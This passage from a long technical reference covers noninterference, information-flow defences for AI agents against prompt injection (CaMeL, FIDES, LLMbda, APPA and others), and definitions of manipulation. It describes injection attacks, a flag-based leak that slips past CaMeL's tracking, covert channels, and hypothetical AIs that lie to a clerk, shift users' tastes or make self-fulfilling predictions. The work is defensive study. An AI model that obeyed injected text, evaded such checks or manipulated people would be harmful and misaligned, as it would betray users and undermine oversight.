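Secure parts can also form an insecure whole. Suppose a machine flips a coin to decide whether to send a secret message, then publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. Because of the coin, "odd" and "even" are equally likely whatever the machine receives, so it satisfies the probabilistic definition. Now suppose two such machines send their messages to each other, and Alice can send secret messages to one of them. Both machines count every message that passes between them, but only one counts Alice's. Their announcements agree if she sends nothing and differ if she sends one message, so anyone who hears both can tell these two cases apart.

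*Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that secure designs also tend to lose their security properties as developers fill in the details step by step. For example, a design that lets a printer handle jobs in any order allows a program that prints Bob's job first only when Alice has nothing secret to print.

### Noninterference and causation

McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, called the proper treatment of causal factors in such definitions "very tricky". Tschantz and colleagues proved a simple correspondence. Alice interferes with Bob exactly when her inputs have a causal effect on his outputs while his own inputs stay fixed. In the notation of the section on differential privacy, noninterference requires, for all of Alice's possible inputs a and a′, all of Bob's inputs b, and every output o that Bob might see,

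Pr( o | do(a), do(b) ) = Pr( o | do(a′), do(b) )

Noninterference has the same form as the causal version of differential privacy with ε = 0, except that Alice's inputs take the place of a person's record.

The theorem allows researchers to use ordinary experiments to look for interference when they can't inspect a system's code. Tschantz and colleagues wanted to know whether Google used people's browsing to choose advertisements. They also proved that an outsider who can't see the code can never be certain of the answer. If the advertisements change after a search, a machine that played back a fixed list of advertisements, whatever anyone searched for, could have produced the same observations. If a system doesn't respond to any input the outsider tries, it may still respond to one that nobody tried.

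A permutation test can nevertheless provide strong evidence of interference. Suppose a researcher starts 12 fresh browsers, picks 6 at random to visit car websites, and then counts the car advertisements each browser receives. The test statistic is the average count for the 6 chosen browsers minus the average for the others. There are 924 ways to choose 6 browsers out of 12. If the browsing had no effect, the actual choice would be no more likely than any other to give the largest difference. If it gives the largest difference, with no ties, the p-value is 1/924, or about 0.1%.

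The test remains valid even though the browsers affected one another. In one experiment, browsers running alone received 37 different advertisements, while those running alongside others received 25. But a positive result doesn't show that Google itself used the data. Google might pass a search to an advertiser, which then changes what it submits to Google. Google alone would then have noninterference, but Google and the advertiser together would not. A negative result doesn't establish noninterference either, and Tschantz and colleagues left the problem of establishing it to future work.

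### Keeping malicious text away from an agent's decisions

AI agents read emails and web pages and use tools, for example to send messages or transfer money. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. In terms of noninterference, the attacker's text is the input to delete and the agent's actions are the output. The agent should take the same important actions as it would without the attacker's text.

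Information-flow control enforces rules of this kind with labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the standard labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Anything an agent derives from several pieces of data takes the most restrictive of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. Before the agent uses a tool, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy, such as "untrusted data may not determine who receives money".

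If the planning model reads one untrusted email, all its later decisions become untrusted and the policy blocks many of its tools. To avoid this, the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner controls the tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. The planner can still issue an instruction such as "send the contents of variable 1 to Bob" without seeing the contents.

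CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a further precaution. Its planner turns the user's request into a program before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policies. CaMeL has no proof that this tracking is sound, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found a way around it. The following program, which uses two public flags that both start as "yes", shows how it works:

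1. If the user's bank balance is high, change the first flag to "no".
2. If the first flag is still "yes", change the second flag to "no".
3. If the second flag is still "yes", email an outsider.

The outsider receives an email only if the balance is high. When it is high, the program never changes the second flag, so CaMeL still labels the flag public and allows the email. To detect the leak, the interpreter would have to analyze what the program would have done with a different balance. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, and whether a policy stopped a run can reveal one bit. Garby and colleagues point out that repeated runs could reveal a whole secret this way.

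Costa and colleagues at Microsoft proved that their own system, FIDES, satisfies a weaker guarantee than noninterference, which they call explicit secrecy. Under this guarantee, the agent can't copy secret data into a public place, but an observer may still infer secrets from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent emails a specialist only when a medical test is positive, sending the email reveals the result, whatever the message says. Full noninterference would essentially forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after using one that may read secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input.

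FIDES can make exceptions for short answers. If the quarantined model may answer only yes or no, malicious text can influence the planner by at most 1 bit, and a policy may allow that. But one bit is enough to decide whether the agent pays an invoice. Like total variation distance, a count of bits doesn't measure how much the outcome matters.

Garby and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It satisfies probabilistic noninterference for every program, including programs that the model writes while the agent is running, with one exception. An observer may learn something from whether a program finishes. Let P and Q be the distributions of what the observer sees with two different secrets, and let f_P and f_Q be the probabilities that the program never finishes, for example because a policy stops it. Then

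total variation distance between P and Q ≤ ( f_P + f_Q ) / 2

If the program fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 4% with the other, the distance is at most 0.03. If it always finishes, the observer learns nothing. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorems.

The theorems hold even if the model misbehaves, but they assume that its responses follow fixed probabilities given the conversation so far, and that all the data sources are part of the program. For the theorems to protect a real user, a developer also has to label the sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. LLMbda allows exceptions with an "endorse" instruction, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Another theorem shows that these exceptions can't be used to leak secrets.

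### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori and tested it on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. The sample is too small to show that Randori did better than CaMeL with its checks off.

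Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, the attacker had replaced the text, and Randori had endorsed the file's contents. Without the ability to endorse data, the agent blocks this attack, but it also can't make the payment when the file is genuine. Removing that ability lowered the share of completed tasks from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus. Labels only partly explain the low number of successful attacks, because in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the agent's plan would never include.

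Two other systems have a similar drawback. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) introduces ELBA, which makes agents write their plans in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler can reject unsafe programs before they run. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) protects agents that remember things between requests. For example, an invoice that an agent saves on Monday may contain an attacker's account number, which becomes dangerous when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed. The Slack tasks involve a workplace messaging service.

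| System and test | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, Slack tasks, GPT 5.4 | 81.0% | 23.8% |
| ELBA, Slack tasks, GPT 5.4 | 76.2% | 47.6% |
| SPA, separate requests | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's loss to plans that use untrusted data in sensitive actions. Many legitimate tasks, such as paying an invoice, require this. A better design can reduce the loss. Under the same kind of policy checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

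Even without these checks, the four recent models that Zhou and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4, resisted all of the standard attacks. Because attackers are improving too, Zhou and colleagues also simulated the worst case by forcing any part of the agent that read a malicious instruction to obey it. Without policy checks, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks, none did, but the share of completed tasks fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

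*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of the lost tasks by offering the agent approved ways around a refusal. For example, the agent can read a web page in a temporary copy of the conversation and bring back only a ticket number and a severity level. It can also ask an authority to approve one specific action. The system completed 87% to 91% of 20 simulated corporate tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded. Without the suggested ways around a refusal, one model's completion rate fell from 88% to 35%. The system guarantees that every exception has the approval of an authority entitled to give it, and that a log records it. Kravchenko and colleagues state that this is not general noninterference.

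### Reversing the roles

All these systems limit which data may influence an agent or where its secrets may go, whereas low impact is about what the agent may influence. If a user asks an AI to get rid of spam and the AI decides to shut down the internet, no malicious text has affected its plan, and every label could be "trusted". Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude such failures from what SPA is meant to prevent.

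But the definition of noninterference works for any two parties. One of Goguen and Meseguer's own examples concerns the commands that create, change or delete a file. If these commands don't interfere with a user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads from the file. The version for an AI that follows is this reference's own. Let a history w list the actions of the AI and of everyone else, and let p_AI(w) be the same list without the AI's actions. Let Z be a protected part of the world, such as a company's payroll records. The AI does not interfere with Z if, for every history w,

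state of Z after w = state of Z after p_AI(w)

If chance plays a role, the definition can allow a tolerance t:

total variation distance between Z after w and Z after p_AI(w) ≤ t

By the theorem of Tschantz and colleagues, a tolerance of zero means that the AI's actions have no causal effect on Z while everyone else's actions stay fixed. The baseline is inaction, and the comparison covers every possible history, however unlikely.

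The definition also covers several AIs at once. If neither of two AIs interferes with Z, deleting the first AI's actions from any history and then the second's leaves Z unchanged at each step, so the two together don't interfere with Z. If each has a tolerance of t, their joint effect is at most 2t. Arbital's pair of mutual replacements can't hide its impact under this definition, because deleting one AI's actions from a history doesn't add any actions by the other. The AI also can't get around the definition by building a robot, provided the definition treats the robot as part of the world and not as another party with its own actions in the history. Deleting the AI's actions then removes the robot as well.

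The AI again needs exceptions to do useful work. It may change anything outside Z, so Z has to contain everything that matters except the task. A designer can also let the AI affect Z through an approved route. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to change a company's main program only if a human reviewer accepts the change. The reviewer acts as Rushby's downgrader, and the agent satisfies the policy even if the reviewer accepts every change without reading it.

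### Inside a closed computer system

A designer can enforce this definition in a computer system that has a complete list of its commands and of how its parts affect one another. Suppose a coding agent may write only in a folder called "work", and Z is the contents of all the other folders. Rushby's theorem then requires two main checks. First, none of the agent's commands may change Z directly. Second, if two states have the same Z, they must still have the same Z after anyone else runs the same command in both. The second check fails if a backup program copies "work" into an archive every night, or if another user's program reads its settings from "work". Such indirect routes are easy to overlook, but the designer can find them by checking each command.

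ELBA already enforces limits of this kind. Its agents can open a file only with a token for the folder that contains it, and they can't forge tokens. ELBA also refuses access if a shortcut in a permitted folder leads to a file elsewhere. In another test, agents wrote bibliographies but could add only entries taken directly from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of their 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of the 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent.

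The list of channels has to include ones that nobody designed for communication. Lecture slides from the University of Oregon summarise Butler Lampson's 1973 classification of the channels through which a dishonest billing program can leak secrets. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the printed bill, a storage channel, such as a lock on a file that another program can check, or a covert channel, which was never meant to carry information. An agent can affect other users through similar channels, for instance by filling the disk or slowing down the processor. A quota protects the disk space, but timing is harder to control. Kravchenko and colleagues leave timing channels outside their proofs.

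### Outside the computer

No complete list of physical channels exists, so nobody can check them one at a time. With zero tolerance and a broad enough Z, even lifting a finger counts as interference. A positive tolerance would permit small disturbances, but someone would have to calculate how likely each action is to change Z in every possible history.

Experiments can't fill this gap. An outsider can't prove noninterference by testing, even inside a computer, and a permutation test needs many units to compare. Tschantz and colleagues used separate browsers as units because treating all of Google as one unit would have given them a sample of one. Researchers could similarly measure an AI's local effects by introducing it in some towns and not in others, but they have only one unit for measuring its effects on the whole world.

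Effects outside the computer are also hard to undo or even record. APPA can discard a temporary copy of a conversation, but it can't recall an email that the agent sent from that copy. If a tool acts but never confirms success, APPA's log of completed effects omits the action.

The definition also misses any influence that passes through people. Suppose an AI falsely tells a payroll clerk that a file is corrupt, and the clerk deletes it. Removing the AI's message from the history leaves the clerk's command in place, so the file is deleted either way and, by this definition, the AI has not interfered. Goguen and Meseguer's model includes what users see and what they do, but not how what they see affects what they do.

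Tschantz and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by treating Google and its advertisers as one system. Doing the same with the AI and the clerk would mean replacing the clerk's recorded commands with a model of how the clerk responds to messages. The false message would then count as interference, but so would a true warning that led the clerk to correct an error in the file.

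## How can a definition permit information and exclude manipulation?

A truthful warning can change what someone does as much as a lie can, and an adviser who never changed anyone's mind would be useless. A test for manipulation therefore can't rely only on the size of an effect. Researchers have also considered how an influence reaches a person, the system's objective, and how the influence works on the person's mind.

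### Routes into and out of a person

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch divides the world at each time t into four parts:

- the interior V_t, such as a person's thoughts (Critch's word is "viscera")
- the passive boundary P_t, which the environment mainly controls, such as the signals in the person's eyes and ears
- the active boundary A_t, which the interior mainly controls, such as speech and movement
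- the environment E_t, which is everything else

With a perfect boundary, the environment affects the interior only through perceptions, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. This amounts to noninterference with one approved route in each direction. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks by mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

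I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂( p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) )

It is zero if X and Y are independent. The leaks in the two directions are

infiltration = average over t of I( V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

exfiltration = average over t of I( P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

The observer already knows the variables after the vertical bar. So infiltration is the information the environment gives about a person's next thoughts and actions, beyond what the person's present thoughts, actions and perceptions already give. Exfiltration is the information the person's thoughts give about the outside world's next state, beyond what is already visible from outside. Critch also allows taking the maximum over time instead of the average.

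Suppose a user is equally likely to be anxious or calm, and an AI scans the user's brain with a device that is right 90% of the time. The two variables are the user's state and the reading. The two correct combinations have a probability of 45% each and the two wrong ones 5% each. If the reading had nothing to do with the state, all four would have a probability of 25%. The mutual information is

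0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

If the user's behaviour doesn't hint at the anxiety, this is the exfiltration for that step, so reading a private state counts as crossing the boundary. But if the AI infers the anxiety from the way the user types, exfiltration is zero. Typing is an action, and an observer who already knows that action can't predict the AI's conclusion any better by also learning the user's state.

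Now suppose the AI chooses at random whether to tell the user that a bank is safe or that it is about to fail, and the user always believes the AI. The AI's choice completely determines the belief, so influence is 1 bit. But infiltration is zero, because the AI's statement changes the belief only through what the user hears. An observer who knows what the user heard learns nothing more about the belief from knowing what the AI said. If an implant wrote the same belief directly into the user's brain, infiltration would be 1 bit.

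The measure therefore detects implants but not lies. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which explains Critch's idea in simpler terms, likewise doesn't count light that reaches the brain through the eyes as a violation. A commenter there objects that blocking every hidden route helps little if someone can still be manipulated through the senses.

The result also depends on the length of a time step, which Critch leaves open. If a step lasts a minute, the AI's sentence reaches the user's belief within one step, and infiltration is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if the sentence were true. Mutual information can also be zero under complete control. If the implant gives every user the same belief at all times, the belief doesn't vary, so infiltration is zero. The online shop that frightens all its customers to the same degree satisfies differential privacy for a similar reason.

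One remedy is to include a person's interpretation of what they perceive in the boundary, as *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* does. A message that bypassed interpretation would then count as infiltration. But honest and manipulative messages arrive through the same senses. A commenter on *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, points out how hard it is to define a membrane that only covert messages bypass. Defining one would already require an account of manipulation.

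Critch thinks a boundary can be crossed without being violated. For example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, may open their membranes to exchange DNA. Alex respects Bailey's boundary if Bailey's own decision rule leads Bailey to open its membrane. This criterion resembles consent, but it is less helpful for protecting people who respond predictably to flattery. Giving in to flattery is part of their decision rule, so a flatterer also meets the criterion.

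### Boundaries that move

Critch describes a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that someone who knows the variables' values can learn nothing more about one side from the other. Abram Demski objected that such a blanket can't follow a moving creature. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* gives the example of a grasshopper that may jump left or right. If the model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed choice of regions. That choice can't depend on which way the grasshopper jumps, so no choice is sure to contain the whole grasshopper and nothing else.

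Demski later withdrew the argument. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, the post that sets it out and credits it to Sam Eisenstat, now carries a note that it made an unnecessary assumption. John Wentworth had replied that a blanket can consist of quantities instead of fixed regions. One such quantity is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is.

This reply allows for boundaries that move, but someone still has to locate the boundary at each moment. Demski also notes that quantities of this kind may no longer fit neatly into a causal model. Without a causal model, it is hard to tell which way influence flows across the boundary, and Critch's distinction between perception and action depends on that direction.

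*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so stable Markov blankets are not a feature of organisms. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* criticises a related body of work for treating a tool of statistical inference as a physical border. It can also be unclear what falls inside a person's boundary. If someone keeps all their appointments in a phone and an AI changes one, the AI may have altered the person's memory or only their surroundings. Mutual information can be calculated either way, but whether the change counts as infiltration depends on which side of the boundary the phone is on.

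### Taking away the incentive

Another approach changes what the AI optimises for, regardless of the route. Researchers use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, to find which parts of the world an AI has a reason to control. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues call a reason to control some variable X an instrumental control incentive. A diagram with one decision by the AI allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the AI's reward. A recommender rewarded for clicks has this incentive over its users' tastes, because its choices affect their tastes, which affect their clicks.

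Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting the chain during training. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs are one example. Let Z be the delicate part, and ā a default action. The designers give each action a the score

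score(a) = expected reward if the AI takes action a, but Z develops as it would have after ā

The AI then gains nothing by changing Z. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still blocking it, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

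In a small example, a recommender shows a new user either mixed videos or angry ones on the first day. Mixed videos get 5 clicks and leave the user's tastes unchanged. Angry videos get 4 clicks and have an 80% chance of giving the user a taste for anger. On the second day, a user with a taste for anger clicks 9 times and any other user clicks 5 times. The default action is to show mixed videos. The last row of the table shows what happens if the angry videos are slightly more popular from the start.

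| Videos on the first day | Clicks that day | Expected clicks next day | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Angry | 4 | 8.2 | 12.2 | 9 |
| Angry, if more popular | 6 | 8.2 | 14.2 | 11 |

In the first case, the ordinary recommender shows angry videos to change the user's tastes, and the path-specific one shows mixed videos. But if angry videos get 6 clicks on the first day, the path-specific recommender shows them too. It counts only the clicks that the user's original tastes would produce, and by that count angry videos are now the better choice. The user still has an 80% chance of acquiring a taste for anger, compared with none under the default, so the total variation distance in tastes is 0.8, the same as if the recommender had intended the change. Once the user has the new taste, the recommender will serve it, just as the other agent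 takes the short path once someone has fallen in the river.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations tended to cause more, because they showed users the same topics more often. The method is safe only if the delicate state is what they call stable, meaning that actions which don't aim to change it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences in many directions, but concede that stability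 is hard to prove.

The designers also have to choose the default and estimate how Z would have developed after it. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of method as hiding an incentive instead of removing it. Changing people's tastes would still be rewarded, but the AI makes its choices as if it would not be.

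Ward and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures. A recommender that loses reward whenever users' preferences depart from their natural course tries not to influence users, and may therefore keep them from developing new interests. A recommender with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them either way. The drawback, Ward and colleagues add, is that such an objective does nothing about echo chambers, which can form without anyone aiming for them. Adding an impact penalty might help, but would bring back some of the bad incentives.

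Removing an AI adviser's incentive to influence the user's beliefs can remove its reason to inform as well as its reason to lie. Suppose an AI earns a reward when its user's savings grow, and the designers treat the user's beliefs as delicate, so they calculate the reward as if those beliefs stayed at their default. Good advice increases savings only by changing what the user believes, so the truth, a lie and silence all get the same score. The designers have to reward the AI for something other than what the user does with the answer.

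### Answers that nobody reads

Requiring accuracy is not enough to exclude manipulation, because a prediction can make itself come true. Suppose someone asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a bank will fail this month. The bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody reads the answer or if people read that it will survive. If they read that it will fail, they withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore does best to predict failure, since that prediction would be right 99% of the time and a prediction of survival only 95%.

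*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a counterfactual oracle that lacks this incentive. Occasionally, an event E hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system later checks whether it was right. The reward is

R′ = I_E × R

where R is the reward for accuracy and I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. Suppose E has a probability of 1%. Predicting survival earns the bank oracle 0.0095 on average and predicting failure 0.0005, so it predicts survival. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result in terms of arrows: the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

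The method suits warnings particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and so make them false. But people lose an answer each time E happens. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes a version in which a coin toss decides whether E happens, so people would lose half of their answers if the coin is fair. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this loss by letting the erasure happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning. The oracle's model of that world then has to be good enough to replace the real test.

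A counterfactual oracle can still have a large effect that it didn't aim for. "The bank has a 5% chance of failing" and "the bank has a 95% chance of surviving" are equally accurate, so the oracle has no reason to prefer either, but the first might start a panic. The automated system must also be able to check the oracle's answers, which is easier for forecasts than for explanations or advice.

### Two messages with the same effect

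An example constructed for this reference shows why the effect on a person's beliefs can't settle whether an adviser manipulated them. Suppose 30% of parents who own a certain smoke alarm believe that it is unsafe. An AI adviser can send them one of two messages:

- "The manufacturer has recalled this alarm because one in five failed its tests."
- "What kind of parent would leave their children with an alarm like that?"

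After either message, 70% of parents believe that the alarm is unsafe, and they replace it. The total variation distance is 0.4 between each result and the baseline, and zero between the two results, so an observer who sees only the parents' final beliefs can't tell which message they received. The messages don't differ in harm either, because the alarm is faulty and replacing it is a good idea.

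The observer could also look at parents whose alarms are sound. The table shows how many parents of each kind believe their alarm is unsafe after hearing from each of three possible advisers.

| Adviser | Alarm is faulty | Alarm is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the test results | 70% | 10% |
| Always shames the parents | 70% | 70% |
| Shames them if the alarm is faulty, otherwise reports the results | 70% | 10% |

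Comparing beliefs across both situations detects the adviser who always shames parents, because the parents' beliefs don't depend on whether their alarms work. This improves on comparing one pair of outcomes. It also reverses the usual demand for indistinguishability, since an informative adviser should leave people with different beliefs when the facts are different. But an adviser who shames parents only when the alarm is faulty produces the same beliefs as the honest adviser in both situations. Telling the two apart requires looking at the messages or finding out how the adviser chose them.

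How parents respond to later evidence might also help distinguish information from manipulation. If they learn that the recall was a mistake, parents who read about the recall have a reason to change their minds, while parents the adviser shamed do not. But this test would misclassify some honest advice. A parent who replaced the alarm because a trustworthy friend said "replace it" wouldn't know that the recall was the friend's reason, and so wouldn't see the mistake as a reason to reconsider.

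### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and indifference

Philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation by how it influences people. One popular criterion is that the influence is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that they don't know about. This specifies what has to be hidden, which other versions of the criterion leave open. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that the hidden part could also be the psychological mechanism or the fact that an AI wrote the message. In the last case, any unlabelled AI text would be manipulative.

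Covertness is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. People make many decisions through mental processes they are unaware of, and influences that work through these are often harmless. Manipulation can also be open. In Klenk's example, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know exactly why. Online services that make cancelling a subscription exhausting do not hide this from their customers either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy, but gives guilt trips as a classic case where it misleads. The parents in the example may know that the adviser is trying to shame them.

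Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people can be mistaken about how a system influenced them, and that asking whether it did can prompt them to say yes. Klenk also raises a moral objection. If influence stops counting as manipulation once the victim notices it, the burden of preventing manipulation falls on victims, who have to get better at noticing it, rather than on the manipulator.

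According to a second account, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This fits the shaming message, which gives the parents no evidence about their alarms. But peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reasoning. And if bypassing reasoning means bypassing conscious deliberation, as Klenk assumes for simplicity, much ordinary testimony would count as manipulation, because people often accept what a credible speaker tells them without thinking it through. Counting an influence as manipulative if it meets any of several criteria identifies more cases of manipulation, but it also includes whatever any one of those criteria wrongly counts as manipulative.

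Other accounts depend on the manipulator's intention, such as an intention to trick someone into a mistaken belief or an inappropriate emotion. This works for a fraudster who uses an AI to write messages, but less well when someone lets software test many versions of a web page and automatically keep the one that sells most. That version may rely on a trick that nobody intended. Carroll, Chan and colleagues therefore say that a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. They admit that researchers don't agree on how to establish this. The more formal tests require knowing the system's goals and its model of the world, which are hard to extract from a language model.

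Klenk prefers to ask whether the influencer cares about giving people reasons. On this view, an influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the influencer's choice of method. The criterion covers both the fraudster and the web page because it can depend on what a method is for rather than on what anyone had in mind. It also covers a recommender that selects what to show in order to hold people's attention.

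Klenk suggests applying the criterion by working out what the system would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and comparing this with what it did say. A discrepancy would be a sign of indifference. This test is close to the simulation-based definition, with a reason-revealing adviser as the ideal adviser. It is also similarly hard to specify the ideal, and Klenk leaves open what revealing reasons involves. In the smoke alarm example, at least, it is fairly clear that an adviser who wanted to reveal reasons would mention the recall.

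The comparison can miss manipulation that Klenk's criterion covers. Suppose a company trains an AI only to sell smoke alarms, and the AI mentions the recall because that happens to sell the most. The AI is manipulative by Klenk's criterion, but its message is word for word the same as the honest adviser's, so a single comparison shows no difference. To expose the AI's indifference, someone would have to find out what it would say if shaming parents sold more alarms.

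Klenk warns that all language models might count as manipulative by this criterion, which would make it useless for telling good uses from bad ones. Training them to predict text doesn't train them to give people good reasons. A program also can't detect manipulation from a message's wording alone, because it depends on context. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or of an ordinary conversation about a promise.

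### Can changeable goals anchor the distinction?

All these accounts assume that people have goals or reasons of their own, which an influence can respect or subvert. Byrnes questions this assumption in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay prompted by research on brain-like AI. People's goals are partly undecided, and many things can change them, including true information. Byrnes doubts there is a principled line between changing someone's goals through good counsel and doing so through manipulation.

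According to Byrnes, people distinguish manipulation from information by tracing an action back to its source. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, the action seems to come from Bob's will rather than theirs. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own. But desires depend on biology, upbringing and circumstances, and the better an AI understood these causes, the less sense it could make of the idea that some desires are truly a person's own.

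People also tend to say "counsel" when they approve of an influence and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes observes that people who are good at changing others' desires usually describe themselves as inspiring or charismatic. An AI with its own goal could similarly keep regarding its influence as helpful advice while gradually moving people's values towards that goal.

The argument is strong against definitions that rely on an uncaused will, but the causes of a belief can still differ. Both messages about the smoke alarm cause parents to change their minds, but the adviser who always reports the test results would have sent a different message if the alarm had passed. This causal difference would remain even with a perfect model of the parents. The distinction helps less with questions about what to want, because no test result shows whether someone ought to want to be a poet. Byrnes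 is mainly concerned with goals of that kind.

Byrnes reviews several possible replies. One is to penalise any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms proposed this as a stopgap, but concedes that it discourages an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. A more appealing baseline is what a person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Good counsel would bring people closer to those conclusions, and manipulation would take them further away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but wonders whether reflection has a single result, whether people would be happy with it, and whether unlimited time would drive them mad. Byrnes also has no idea how to train an AI to pursue something so abstract.

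The AI could instead provide information without caring what people end up wanting, much as it would with a path-specific objective. Byrnes finds that this matches human intuitions well. But an AI that didn't care whether anyone understood would be a poor teacher, because it would have no reason to notice where a student is confused and look for a better explanation. Designers might try to reward understanding while treating desires as delicate, but the two are hard to separate, since someone who learns how a farm treats its animals may stop wanting to eat meat.

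A commenter on the essay argues that a solution probably exists. A general problem-solver has to divide problems into smaller ones and assign them to different parts of itself. If each part could take over the others to serve its own task, the whole would get little done, so a capable AI must contain some rule against manipulation between its parts. The commenter admits that this doesn't show what the rule is. Byrnes replies that people manage without one, because they keep the larger goal in mind while working on a smaller one. Someone drying a sweater for an evening out still remembers wanting to look nice. Even if there is such a rule, it may not work between an AI and a person, because it applies to parts that share a goal, and an AI and a person may not share one.

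The remaining option is to do without a definition and train the AI on people's judgements about which influences are acceptable. Klenk notes that people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation, and that their judgements sometimes differ strikingly from the philosophical accounts. Byrnes worries more that an AI could slowly change those judgements. Klenk imagines a similar case where an AI persuades its users that covert influence is legitimate, and argues that designers should not then simply revise their theory to match. Designers could keep the AI from changing the standard by using only judgements that people made before they encountered it. This is a starting-state baseline, so it would also exclude anything people have since learned about how manipulation works.

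## Can an auditor test whether a system changes its users' decisions?

An auditor can check whether messages change what people do without being able to say which ones are manipulative. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) presents an audit for the algorithms that choose what each user sees. This audit is the most direct published application of indistinguishability to influence on people. The auditor needs neither the algorithm's code nor any record of what users decide.

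### Two feeds for identical people

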